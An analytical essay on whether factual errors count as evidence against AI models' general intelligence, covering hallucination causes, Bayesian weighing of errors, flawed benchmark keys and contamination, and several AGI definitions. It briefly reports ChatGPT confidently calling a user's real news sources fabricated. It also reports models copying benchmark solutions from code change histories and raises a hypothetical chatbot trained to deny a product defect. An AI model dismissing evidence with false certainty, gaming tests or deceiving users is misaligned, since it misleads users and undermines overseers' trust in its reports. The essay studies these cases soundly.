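# Do factual errors count as evidence against an AI model's general intelligence?

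## What is being claimed when a false answer is held against a model?

General intelligence is the ability to handle many different kinds of cognitive task, including new ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that ability in a machine. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now prove theorems, write software and operate computers, and several researchers and company heads have said that these models have reached AGI or are close to it. The same models also contradict well-established facts, often fluently and without any sign of doubt. Critics cite these errors as evidence that the models are not generally intelligent, while defenders reply that intelligent people get facts wrong too. Much of the disagreement depends on what an error would prove, which neither side explains very often.

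### The Greenland case

In January 2026 Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm and major investor in ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, announced that AGI had arrived, defining it as "the ability to figure things out". Lewis Liu, an AI scientist and investor, tested this claim in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, an opinion column for the London newspaper City AM. He asked several models, including ChatGPT 5.2 on its highest setting for reasoning and research, to analyse the crisis over Greenland that was then straining the Western alliance, and gave them a screenshot of the Wikipedia page about it. Every model replied that the page was a fabrication. When Liu cited news reports, ChatGPT still replied that he should relax and that "this is not a real crisis".

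The crisis was real, so the answer was false. Liu argues that the models had learned the alliance's traditional norms from their training data and could not produce an answer that contradicted them, even when given primary sources. Liu also objects that models reflect their developers' political leanings and give different answers to the same prompt, and concludes that today's systems should be called "Artificial Narrow Intelligence".

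That is a lot to conclude from one user's report in an opinion column. Liu does not print the prompts or full replies, so nobody can repeat the test, and does not say whether ChatGPT searched the web, which matters more than almost anything else for a breaking event. OpenAI has since released several newer models. Still, the report describes two failures that should be judged separately. A model may well deny an event at first simply because its training data predate it. Continuing to deny it after the user supplies news reports is a failure to revise its answer, which bears much more directly on "figuring things out".

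### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a neural network receives a huge amount of text and predicts each next token. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. Predicting well takes more than grammar, since to continue "The capital of Australia is" correctly, the network needs weights that link Australia with Canberra. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks next-word prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that mastering language therefore makes a much broader range of tasks possible.

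Developers then train the model further, on worked examples and graded attempts, to answer questions, follow instructions and work through a problem in writing before it answers. The model still produces text in the same way. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far; the software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. This process produces both true and false sentences, and it doesn't include a check against the world unless developers add one, such as a web search. Because of the randomness, a second try can give a different answer. The model also continues from what it has already written, so an early false statement can lead to more. This may have contributed to ChatGPT's persistence over Greenland.

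A model's answer thus draws on its weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends, and on the text in front of it: the question, any documents or search results, and its own written reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, from the Israeli news site ynet, says the model's training knowledge ends at 30 April 2026 and that it can take in about 1.05 million tokens of text, enough for several long books. In the Greenland case, the screenshot was part of the text in front of the model, while the assumption that no such crisis could happen came from the weights, if Liu is right.

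### Where factual errors come from

Whether a sentence is an error depends on what one checks it against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that a fictional character has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might mark it right.

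Their definition therefore requires an evaluator to fix some things in advance: a reference world, which settles what is true; the part of that world that the model can see; and a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when sources disagree. Given these, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. By this rule a page-long answer with a single wrong date is a hallucination, and so is a biography invented from start to finish. The definition is also wider than the more usual sense of the word, a plausible falsehood that a model states as if it were true. (Some authors prefer "confabulation" for that.)

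Judged against the real world of January 2026, ChatGPT's answer about Greenland was false. The conflict policy helps diagnose the error. Anyone can forge a screenshot, and a model that trusted every uploaded image would be easy to fool, so some resistance was reasonable. But the risk of forgery justifies answering "I cannot confirm this", not the flat denial ChatGPT gave.

The causes of factual errors vary a good deal:

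- Missing knowledge: a model that never learned the result names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature, when Jon Fosse won (the names are from an example that Liu and colleagues constructed).
- A guess: the OpenAI paper *Why language models hallucinate* describes a model that gave three different wrong dates, on three tries, for one researcher's birthday, although the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it.
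- Outdated information: without a web search, GPT-6 Astra might name as a country's president someone who left office in June 2026.
- A misconception learned from people: a model repeats the popular belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.
- A slip in reasoning: a model summarises an article in which a company earned $2.1 billion against a forecast of $2.3 billion, and writes that the company beat the forecast.
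- A falsehood the model was told or trained to state: Google's AI presented an April Fools' satire as fact, a case that *New sources of inaccuracy* recalls, and a company could equally well train its chatbot to deny a defect in a product.

More than one of these causes can contribute to the same error. The model gave false birthdays because it lacked the information and guessed anyway. The Greenland error seems to have begun with outdated information and continued because the model reasoned badly about new evidence. Someone who sees only the false sentence often can't tell what caused it, even though different causes reveal very different things about the model. An outdated fact mostly shows when training stopped, while a summary that swaps two numbers from the text the model was given shows a fault in how it handled the task.

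### Three claims in one complaint

A person who holds a false answer against a model's general intelligence may have any of several conclusions in mind, and a person who waves the answer away may be rejecting only one of them. The main positions are:

1. An error disqualifies the system. A generally intelligent system would never make an error of this kind; this system made one; so it is not generally intelligent.

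2. An error lowers the estimate of the system's intelligence. Errors of this kind are more common in systems that lack general intelligence than in systems that have it, so an observer who sees one should become somewhat less confident that the system has it.

3. An error is irrelevant. Generally intelligent systems make errors of this kind just as often as other systems do, so the error is no evidence either way.

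The argument for disqualification is logically valid, and a single error is enough to complete it, but it depends on the premise that a generally intelligent being never makes that kind of error. One generally intelligent being that does so refutes the premise. This refutation does not show that the error is irrelevant. In many exchanges, a critic presents an error as fatal, a defender shows that it is not, and both then wrongly treat it as having no weight. Irrelevance is a strong claim, since it requires the error to be equally common among systems with and without general intelligence. The claim that an error lowers the estimate of a model's general intelligence is more modest, but it takes more work to defend because it must specify by how much. A proof of a hard theorem can easily outweigh a small reduction but may not outweigh a large one.

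It also matters whether the complaint concerns one error or a pattern. Someone can consistently hold that a single wrong date means next to nothing and that a system which is wrong about dates half the time, with full confidence, does not qualify as generally intelligent. Some complaints are not about intelligence at all. Lewis Liu warns that policymakers who rely on these tools to understand Greenland could be misled, and if his account is accurate, that warning stands whatever one calls the system. But in his column's subheading, ChatGPT's answer is "giving lie to" Sequoia's announcement, which implies that the error is disqualifying. The column's evidence, one event and a handful of models, supports at most a lower estimate of the system's intelligence.

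### The dispute of 2026

The most prominent defence of the models is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, which answers yes. Erika Johnson, describing the comment for the University of California, explains that the authors grade the evidence in three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans achieve either. They find that the leading models already meet the first two.

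Chen and colleagues write that hallucination is becoming less common, but that it "does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", since humans also have false memories and cognitive biases. On this view, errors could still lower the estimate of a model's intelligence, and the remark that hallucinations are getting rarer would have little point if errors had no weight at all. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a reader named Elisa Freschi quotes the passage and objects that the word "hallucination" covers two different things. A model, she says, merely picks the wrong statistical correlate, which is why its mistakes can look so unlike human ones. Tim Maudlin argues in the same thread that outputs alone cannot settle the matter, because a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without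 any intelligence. If he is right, the models' successes prove less than Chen and colleagues need, however few errors the models make.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in Nature with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and Marcus posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in his newsletter. In the longer version, they argue that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and they name flexibility, generality and reliability as its core properties. They cite an experiment in which people and models judged the trustworthiness of news outlets under identical conditions. The final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended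 to give confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

That finding concerns confidence rather than falsehood, and it matches the behaviour in the Greenland report quite closely. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that persistent unreliability disqualifies a model, not that a single false answer does. Chen and colleagues could accept that one false answer is not disqualifying and still disagree about how much reliability general intelligence requires, which depends on the definition one starts from. In the same reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because, they say, the models mainly search and recombine existing techniques. That argument looks weaker since September, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, generated by an internal model, for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about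 the equations of fluid flow.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked there whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa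 Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, was less guarded and declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reported the declaration on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

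Two days later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both men's statements and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. There is also no generally accepted test. A false answer can count against "the ability to figure things out", because that phrase at least describes something a system might fail to do, but it cannot count against a spiritual concept. Anyone who wants to hold Astra's mistakes against Brockman or Huang first has to supply a definition, and the argument is then about that definition.

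The scores that the AGI Society collected for Astra could support either side. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, even with tools. The society also points out that a stronger internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra only formalised and verified, and that one system's abilities are not automatically another's. The same caution applies to errors, so what ChatGPT 5.2 got wrong about Greenland in January is only indirect evidence about Astra.

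The sides have since moved no closer, partly because they weigh different things. Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed for an article of 17 September, dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions; a pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. On that view, many factual errors would lower a model's level of intelligence but not its generality, which comes close to making them irrelevant to the "G" in AGI. Two pioneers of AGI research, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, remain unconvinced by present systems, but for reasons other than false answers. Goertzel thinks the models lack a creative spark, and Bach objects to the vast amounts of text and computing power they consume.

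Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, counts errors as evidence against a model's general intelligence. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in October 2026 he predicted AGI within two to three years. In an April interview he had listed what was still missing, including continual learning, better memory and sounder reasoning, and he also regards greater consistency as essential. So by his standard, a model that solves hard mathematics but still makes basic logical mistakes is not yet AGI, though he expects developers to fix this problem before the end of the decade.

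## When does a factual error count as evidence?

An error, however absurd, is evidence against general intelligence only if a generally intelligent system is less likely to make it than a system without general intelligence. This follows from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the Weak Likelihood Principle: an observation supports a hypothesis if and only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

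### Weighing one error

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of the error if the system is generally intelligent, divided by its probability if the system is not. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns this ratio into a change of opinion:

*odds after the error = odds before the error × likelihood ratio*

The odds are the probability that the system is generally intelligent divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 33% means odds of 1 to 2.

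Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a model is generally intelligent. The model then summarises an article and swaps two of its figures. The observer thinks that a generally intelligent system would make this error with probability 0.2 and that any other system would make it with probability 0.4. (The probabilities in this example and all those below are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.4, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 2, and the probability that the model is generally intelligent falls from 50% to 33%.

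A wrong birthday for an obscure person is much weaker evidence against general intelligence. Nobody can work out a birthday by reasoning, so general intelligence helps very little. The probability of the error might be 0.30 for a model with general intelligence and 0.32 for a model without it. The ratio is then about 0.94, and an observer who was 50% confident that the model has general intelligence ends at 48%.

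The observer's initial confidence also matters. Someone who was 90% confident in the model drops to 82% after seeing the swapped figures, and someone who was 10% confident drops to 5%. Both have responded correctly to the error, but they still disagree almost as much as before.

Saying that an error disqualifies a system means assigning zero probability to a generally intelligent system making that error. The likelihood ratio is then zero, and so is the probability that the system is generally intelligent, whatever the starting odds. No later success can raise it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats this as an extended version of falsification. If the probability of the error is above zero, however small, the starting odds still matter. Suppose a generally intelligent system would make the error once in a thousand times and other systems 40% of the time.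 An observer who was 50% sure that the system was generally intelligent drops to about 0.2%, but one who was 99% sure drops only to about 20%. A critic who says "disqualifies" but means "extremely unlikely" is making a much stronger claim than intended.

Nobody has measured these probabilities. Estimates of the first have to rely on people, the only undisputed examples of general intelligence. The second is harder still to estimate, because "not generally intelligent" covers everything from a pocket calculator to a model that falls just short. As *Inductive Logic* notes, a hypothesis of the form "none of the above" almost never gives an observation a definite probability. Naming a specific rival helps, such as a model that has absorbed the same text but cannot cope with unfamiliar tasks. Even then, the ranking (swapped figures count for more than a wrong birthday) is much more reliable than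 the percentages.

### When many errors count as few

Likelihood ratios multiply when the errors are independent, meaning that for a given kind of system, one error does not make the next more probable. Five independent errors like the swapped figures each halve the odds, taking them from even to 1 to 32, or a probability of 3%. But suppose the model misread a table heading once and then copied five figures from the wrong column. After the misreading, either kind of system would get the other four figures wrong too, so they add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 33%. A list of the five errors would not show whether they were independent. Asking the same question five times in slightly different words can also produce errors that are not independent.

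Errors by different models can share a cause too. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared twelve language models from six developers on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. If the models had picked among the wrong options at random, only about 20 questions would show that much agreement. The models may have learned the same mistake from overlapping web pages, or the official answers may be wrong. Either way, twelve wrong answers to one of these questions count as far fewer than twelve separate pieces of evidence.

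### How the error came to light

Someone who sets out to find an error will probably find one. Suppose a critic tries twenty swapped-figures questions and reports only that the model got something wrong. A generally intelligent system with a 0.2 chance of error on each question would make at least one error with probability 0.99. For a system that isn't generally intelligent, the probability is above 0.999. The critic's report should therefore lower an undecided observer's confidence that the model is generally intelligent only from 50% to 49.7%. The same error on a single question chosen in advance would have lowered it to 33%.

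Leaving out the correct answers can reverse the conclusion. If the model gets two of ten independent questions wrong, counting only the errors lowers the probability that it has general intelligence from 50% to 20%. But each correct answer is also evidence, because it has a probability of 0.8 if the model has general intelligence and 0.6 if it doesn't. Counting all ten answers raises the probability from 50% to 71%.

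Funny errors go through a similar filter, though no one plans it. Users share the rare answer that makes people laugh, and the rest stay private. Over millions of conversations, either kind of system will almost certainly produce such an answer. Its popularity is a poor guide to how often the model makes that mistake.

Developers also select which results to report, since a company is more likely to announce a theorem its model proved than the ones it failed to prove. This selection weakens the evidence when a system without general intelligence would probably have produced the reported result after enough attempts. It matters less for very hard theorems, because such a system might fail to prove them however many times it tried. The two sides disagree, among other things, about how probable that failure is.

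### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark counts an answer as an error when it differs from the official answer, and official answers are wrong surprisingly often. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed. It found fault with 65: the official answer was wrong in 18 and outdated in one, another answer was defensible in 22, and 24 questions were ambiguous. It found no faults in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. The count of 65 may be too high, because an auditor trained on similar text could share the other models' mistakes. Still, when every model misses a question, there is good reason to suspect the official answer.

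For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. Only 668 passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. One faulty question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each token. Test-takers had to say how often the larger model would accept the drafts if the two models were identical. The correct theoretical answer is exactly 100%, but the answer key gave a lower rate because of small numerical differences between computations on the hardware.

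On the questions whose wording or key the team had corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained 30 to 40 percentage points. The models had also looked badly overconfident on these questions. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Part of the gain may come from the method, because the reviewers used disagreement between models and the key as one of their signals. But if OpenAI tested Astra on the original version, some of the Astra answers marked wrong were probably right.

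A bad key can even make an apparent error count in a system's favor. The more a system knows, the more likely a bad key is to mark it wrong, so the likelihood ratio can exceed 1. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this reversal to find bad keys. They compared 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models did worse. Of the 200 questions their method ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. They also point out that developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the mistakes. One bad key can then produce what looks like the same model error in several tests.

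Experts are sometimes wrong too. In 1980, a system that attributed most stomach ulcers to a bacterium would have been right, even though it contradicted the medical textbooks.

### What the successes are worth

The same rule applies to a model's successes. Suppose a generally intelligent system would solve a certain hard problem with probability 0.6 and any other system with probability 0.2. A correct solution then raises an undecided observer's confidence that the model is generally intelligent from 50% to 75%. But if the problem and its solution were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a system could succeed by remembering them. The probabilities might then be 0.95 and 0.90, and a correct solution would raise the observer's confidence only to 51%.

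OpenAI found both faulty scoring and contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix problems in real software and runs hidden tests on the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the instructions did not, and it had apparently learned of the option from the software's release notes.

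OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, some because the tests reject good solutions and others because they accept incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. These flaws can make a model look worse or better than it is, and the total score doesn't show which effect is larger.

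It is hard to say how much to discount successes in general. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a search of all the training data for benchmark questions. In the worst-affected part, 0.026% of documents matched, and the developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Even this small share can matter, because a few documents can contain a large share of a test. The search looked for matching strings of eight tokens, so it can miss a reworded question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public, include such reworded duplicates. Training on duplicates of some questions can also raise a model's score on the rest of the same benchmark while mostly leaving its scores on related benchmarks unchanged, as one would expect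 if the model had learned the test rather than the subject. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination, and concludes that one can rarely rule it out.

Contamination can rarely be ruled out, but that doesn't mean it explains the scores. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) rewrote 100 exam questions so that they described people and things indirectly. Six older models lost seven percentage points on average, which fits memorised wording, but GPT-4o lost nothing. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options of a medical question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this about a quarter of the time. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct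 and 81.0% of the others. That gap may reflect easy questions more than memory, because it nearly disappears when models are compared on the same question. Hiding the answer options lowered average accuracy much more, from 82.3% to 50.9%. On these tests, the help that models got from seeing the options therefore seems a better reason than contamination to discount their scores.

Contamination is little reason to discount a proof of an open problem, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, because nobody had published a solution for the model to memorise.

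### Does it matter how engineers built the system?

When we discount a memorised answer, we use knowledge of where the answer came from. A comment on Daily Nous, posted under the name of the philosopher Tim Maudlin, applies the same idea to a system's whole design. It responds to Chen and colleagues, who claim that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should do the same with AI.

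Maudlin replies that we know more about other people than how they behave. We know that they have human brains and, usually, that they aren't cheating with a phone, so we have good reason to think they reach their answers in roughly the way we do. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. A glance is enough in a grocery shop, but not for someone who knows that many people have spent a long time making convincing imitations. He argues that an inference to the best explanation has to take account of all available information, including the fact that a large team of engineers built the system. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

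This argument is sound, because background knowledge can change both probabilities in a likelihood ratio. If engineers have trained a system on vast amounts of human writing to produce humanlike answers, a humanlike answer is more probable even if the system lacks general intelligence, so it is weaker evidence of general intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* makes the point more harshly, accusing the AI industry of using language to "forge the evidence" of thought.

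Another reader asks Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could by itself persuade him that a system is intelligent. He says no, citing his look-up table of right answers. He grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but considers this irrelevant. He is right that the table's size doesn't affect whether good output guarantees intelligence. But it matters a great deal to how strongly good output supports intelligence, since an explanation that requires an impossible object has a probability close to zero. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being so large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

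Vannacci (2026) sets a related standard in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, arguing that evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour that the known mechanism of language models cannot fully explain. According to Vannacci, we know this mechanism because people designed the models to predict tokens, and it is enough to explain what they do. But presumably some mechanism fully explains human behaviour too, and people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists worked it out. Vannacci could answer that people need no such test because we get the concept of intelligence from human intelligence. The argument would then depend on the special status of people rather than on whether the mechanism is known. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't tell us what the network has to compute to predict them well, which is where any intelligence would be.

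If a system's design affects how much its successes count as evidence, it must also affect how much its errors count. We normally judge a mistake by what it would mean in a person. An adult who can read but cannot count the r's in "strawberry" probably has a serious problem. A language model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than as ten letters, so the same mistake is much weaker evidence about its general ability. Similarly, never having heard of the Greenland crisis would be alarming in a diplomat but is much less informative about a model's general ability.

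An error can count against a model even when we know how the model was designed. A person who swaps two figures in a summary may be tired or hungry, and we make allowances for that. A model doesn't get tired or hungry, so the same mistake may count more against a model than against a person.

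## How much do errors count under different definitions of general intelligence?

The likelihood ratios in the previous section compared a system that is generally intelligent with one that isn't, so they depend on what "generally intelligent" means. If general intelligence is a hidden ability, a false answer is evidence of whether a system has it. But if the definition includes reliability, a system that is wrong too often doesn't meet it, and a critic only has to establish how often the system is wrong.

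### Errors as lost reward

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and numerical rewards in return. Its universal intelligence is

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

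The formula has no term for truth. A falsehood lowers the score only if it reduces the agent's reward, and it can raise the score in an environment that rewards bluffing. Suppose a one-question quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The best policy is always to guess. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points instead, the best policy is to answer only when more than 75% sure. The same ideal agent would therefore state falsehoods more often under the first scoring rule than under the second.

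Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this definition in support of their view because it makes robustness central to intelligence. They are partly right, since an agent needs to do well in many environments to get a high score. But V is an expected value, so consistency itself doesn't raise the score. An agent that earns 0.5 every time scores the same as one that earns 1 on half its attempts and 0 on the rest. We also can't use the formula to settle a real dispute about a chatbot, because there is no general procedure for calculating K.

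### Sufficient depth and human reliability

Chen and colleagues start from the informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They ask for both breadth and depth. Breadth, as Johnson explains, means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold, because they think any would be arbitrary.

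One wrong date makes no difference under this definition. Frequent errors would reduce a model's depth in the fields where they occur, whether that is only medicine or every field. It is unclear how frequent or widespread errors must be to disqualify a model, since "almost all" leaves room for exceptions and Chen and colleagues don't specify which tasks a system may fail. They do object to industry leaders who demand perfect reliability, which nobody expects of an individual person.

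Their examples nevertheless rely heavily on accuracy. To show that intelligence doesn't require a body, they describe an entity that answers every question accurately but never moves (a reader quotes the passage on Daily Nous). To show that it doesn't require independent goals, they describe the Oracle of Delphi as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. An oracle that was fluent but wrong one time in five would be a much less convincing example. This suggests that reliability matters more to our ordinary judgments of intelligence than they allow in their quick reply about hallucination. It doesn't refute their position, because accuracy could be enough for intelligence without being necessary.

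Quattrociocchi and colleagues make reliability part of general intelligence and call models' reliability failures "central rather than peripheral", but they don't give an acceptable error rate. Marcus, a co-author, came closer to a standard in 2022, when he defined AGI as a flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He consulted Goertzel and Legg on the wording and still stands by it.

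Applying this standard requires choosing which people to compare the model with and which questions to test. A model may be more reliable than most adults about organic chemistry and less reliable about whether a news story is real. If it has to match their reliability in every field, one weak field disqualifies it. If it only has to match their average reliability across fields, its strength in chemistry can make up for its weakness in judging news.

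Marcus also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AGI will have arrived when it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI models cannot. By that test, getting an obscure birthday wrong doesn't count against a model, because ordinary people don't know it either. An occasional slip also doesn't count, because the model can still solve the problem.

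The two camps disagree less about breadth than their conclusions suggest. Marcus calls language models "broad, shallow intelligence", granting that they can attempt many kinds of problems. He takes their ludicrous answers as a sign that their good answers are shallow too, and that the models often use words without understanding them. Chen and colleagues think the models have real depth despite their errors. Counting errors isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because both views are compatible with the same number of errors.

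### Four points in a hundred

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offer something more concrete. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they turn this into a score from 0 to 100%. The score covers ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10 points:

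| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hallucination is scored under long-term memory retrieval, which is worth ten points. Six are for fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a pencil, and four are for avoiding hallucination. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received zero out of four.

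To earn the four points, a system must keep its hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions, without external tools such as a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues also give sample questions with false premises, such as a request to describe Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. The points appear to be all or nothing, so a system that hallucinates on 6% of the questions gets zero, as does one that hallucinates on 60%. A system that always answered "I don't know" would pass but do terribly on general knowledge.

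GPT-5 fell 43 points short of 100. Hallucination accounts for 4 of those points, speed for 7 and the inability to store new memories for 10. Other factual errors would count under other abilities, such as general knowledge for naming the wrong president or reading for swapping two figures in a summary. ChatGPT's failure to revise its answer about Greenland is harder to classify. The closest match is probably "adaptation", the ability to drop a rule when feedback shows that it no longer works. Adaptation is worth one point, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

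Under the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, only a score of 100% counts as AGI. A system that had mastered everything else but still hallucinated too often would score 96%, so hallucination would lower its score by only four percentage points but still keep it from qualifying. Marcus, who co-wrote the paper, can therefore endorse the definition and still treat reliability as essential.

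OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-5, and neither model's total applies to GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models. Anyone can grade a newer system, because the definition consists of task descriptions rather than one fixed dataset, but two graders could reach different totals.

### When strengths hide failures

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which is known as compensatory scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

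Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the way the scores are combined. General intelligence, he argues, requires adequate ability in every essential area, because the abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory limits reasoning, for example, however good the reasoning might otherwise be. ("Coherence" here means balance among abilities. It has nothing to do with whether a system's claims support one another.) He replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean:

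*M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)*

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1, the result is the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more sharply. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score.

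For GPT-5, Fourati reports an arithmetic mean of 58 (Hendrycks and colleagues report 57), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. For GPT-4, the three means are 27, 0 and 0. He considers the harmonic mean too harsh and the arithmetic mean too generous, so he averages the generalized mean over all values of p from −1 (harmonic) to 1 (arithmetic), which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

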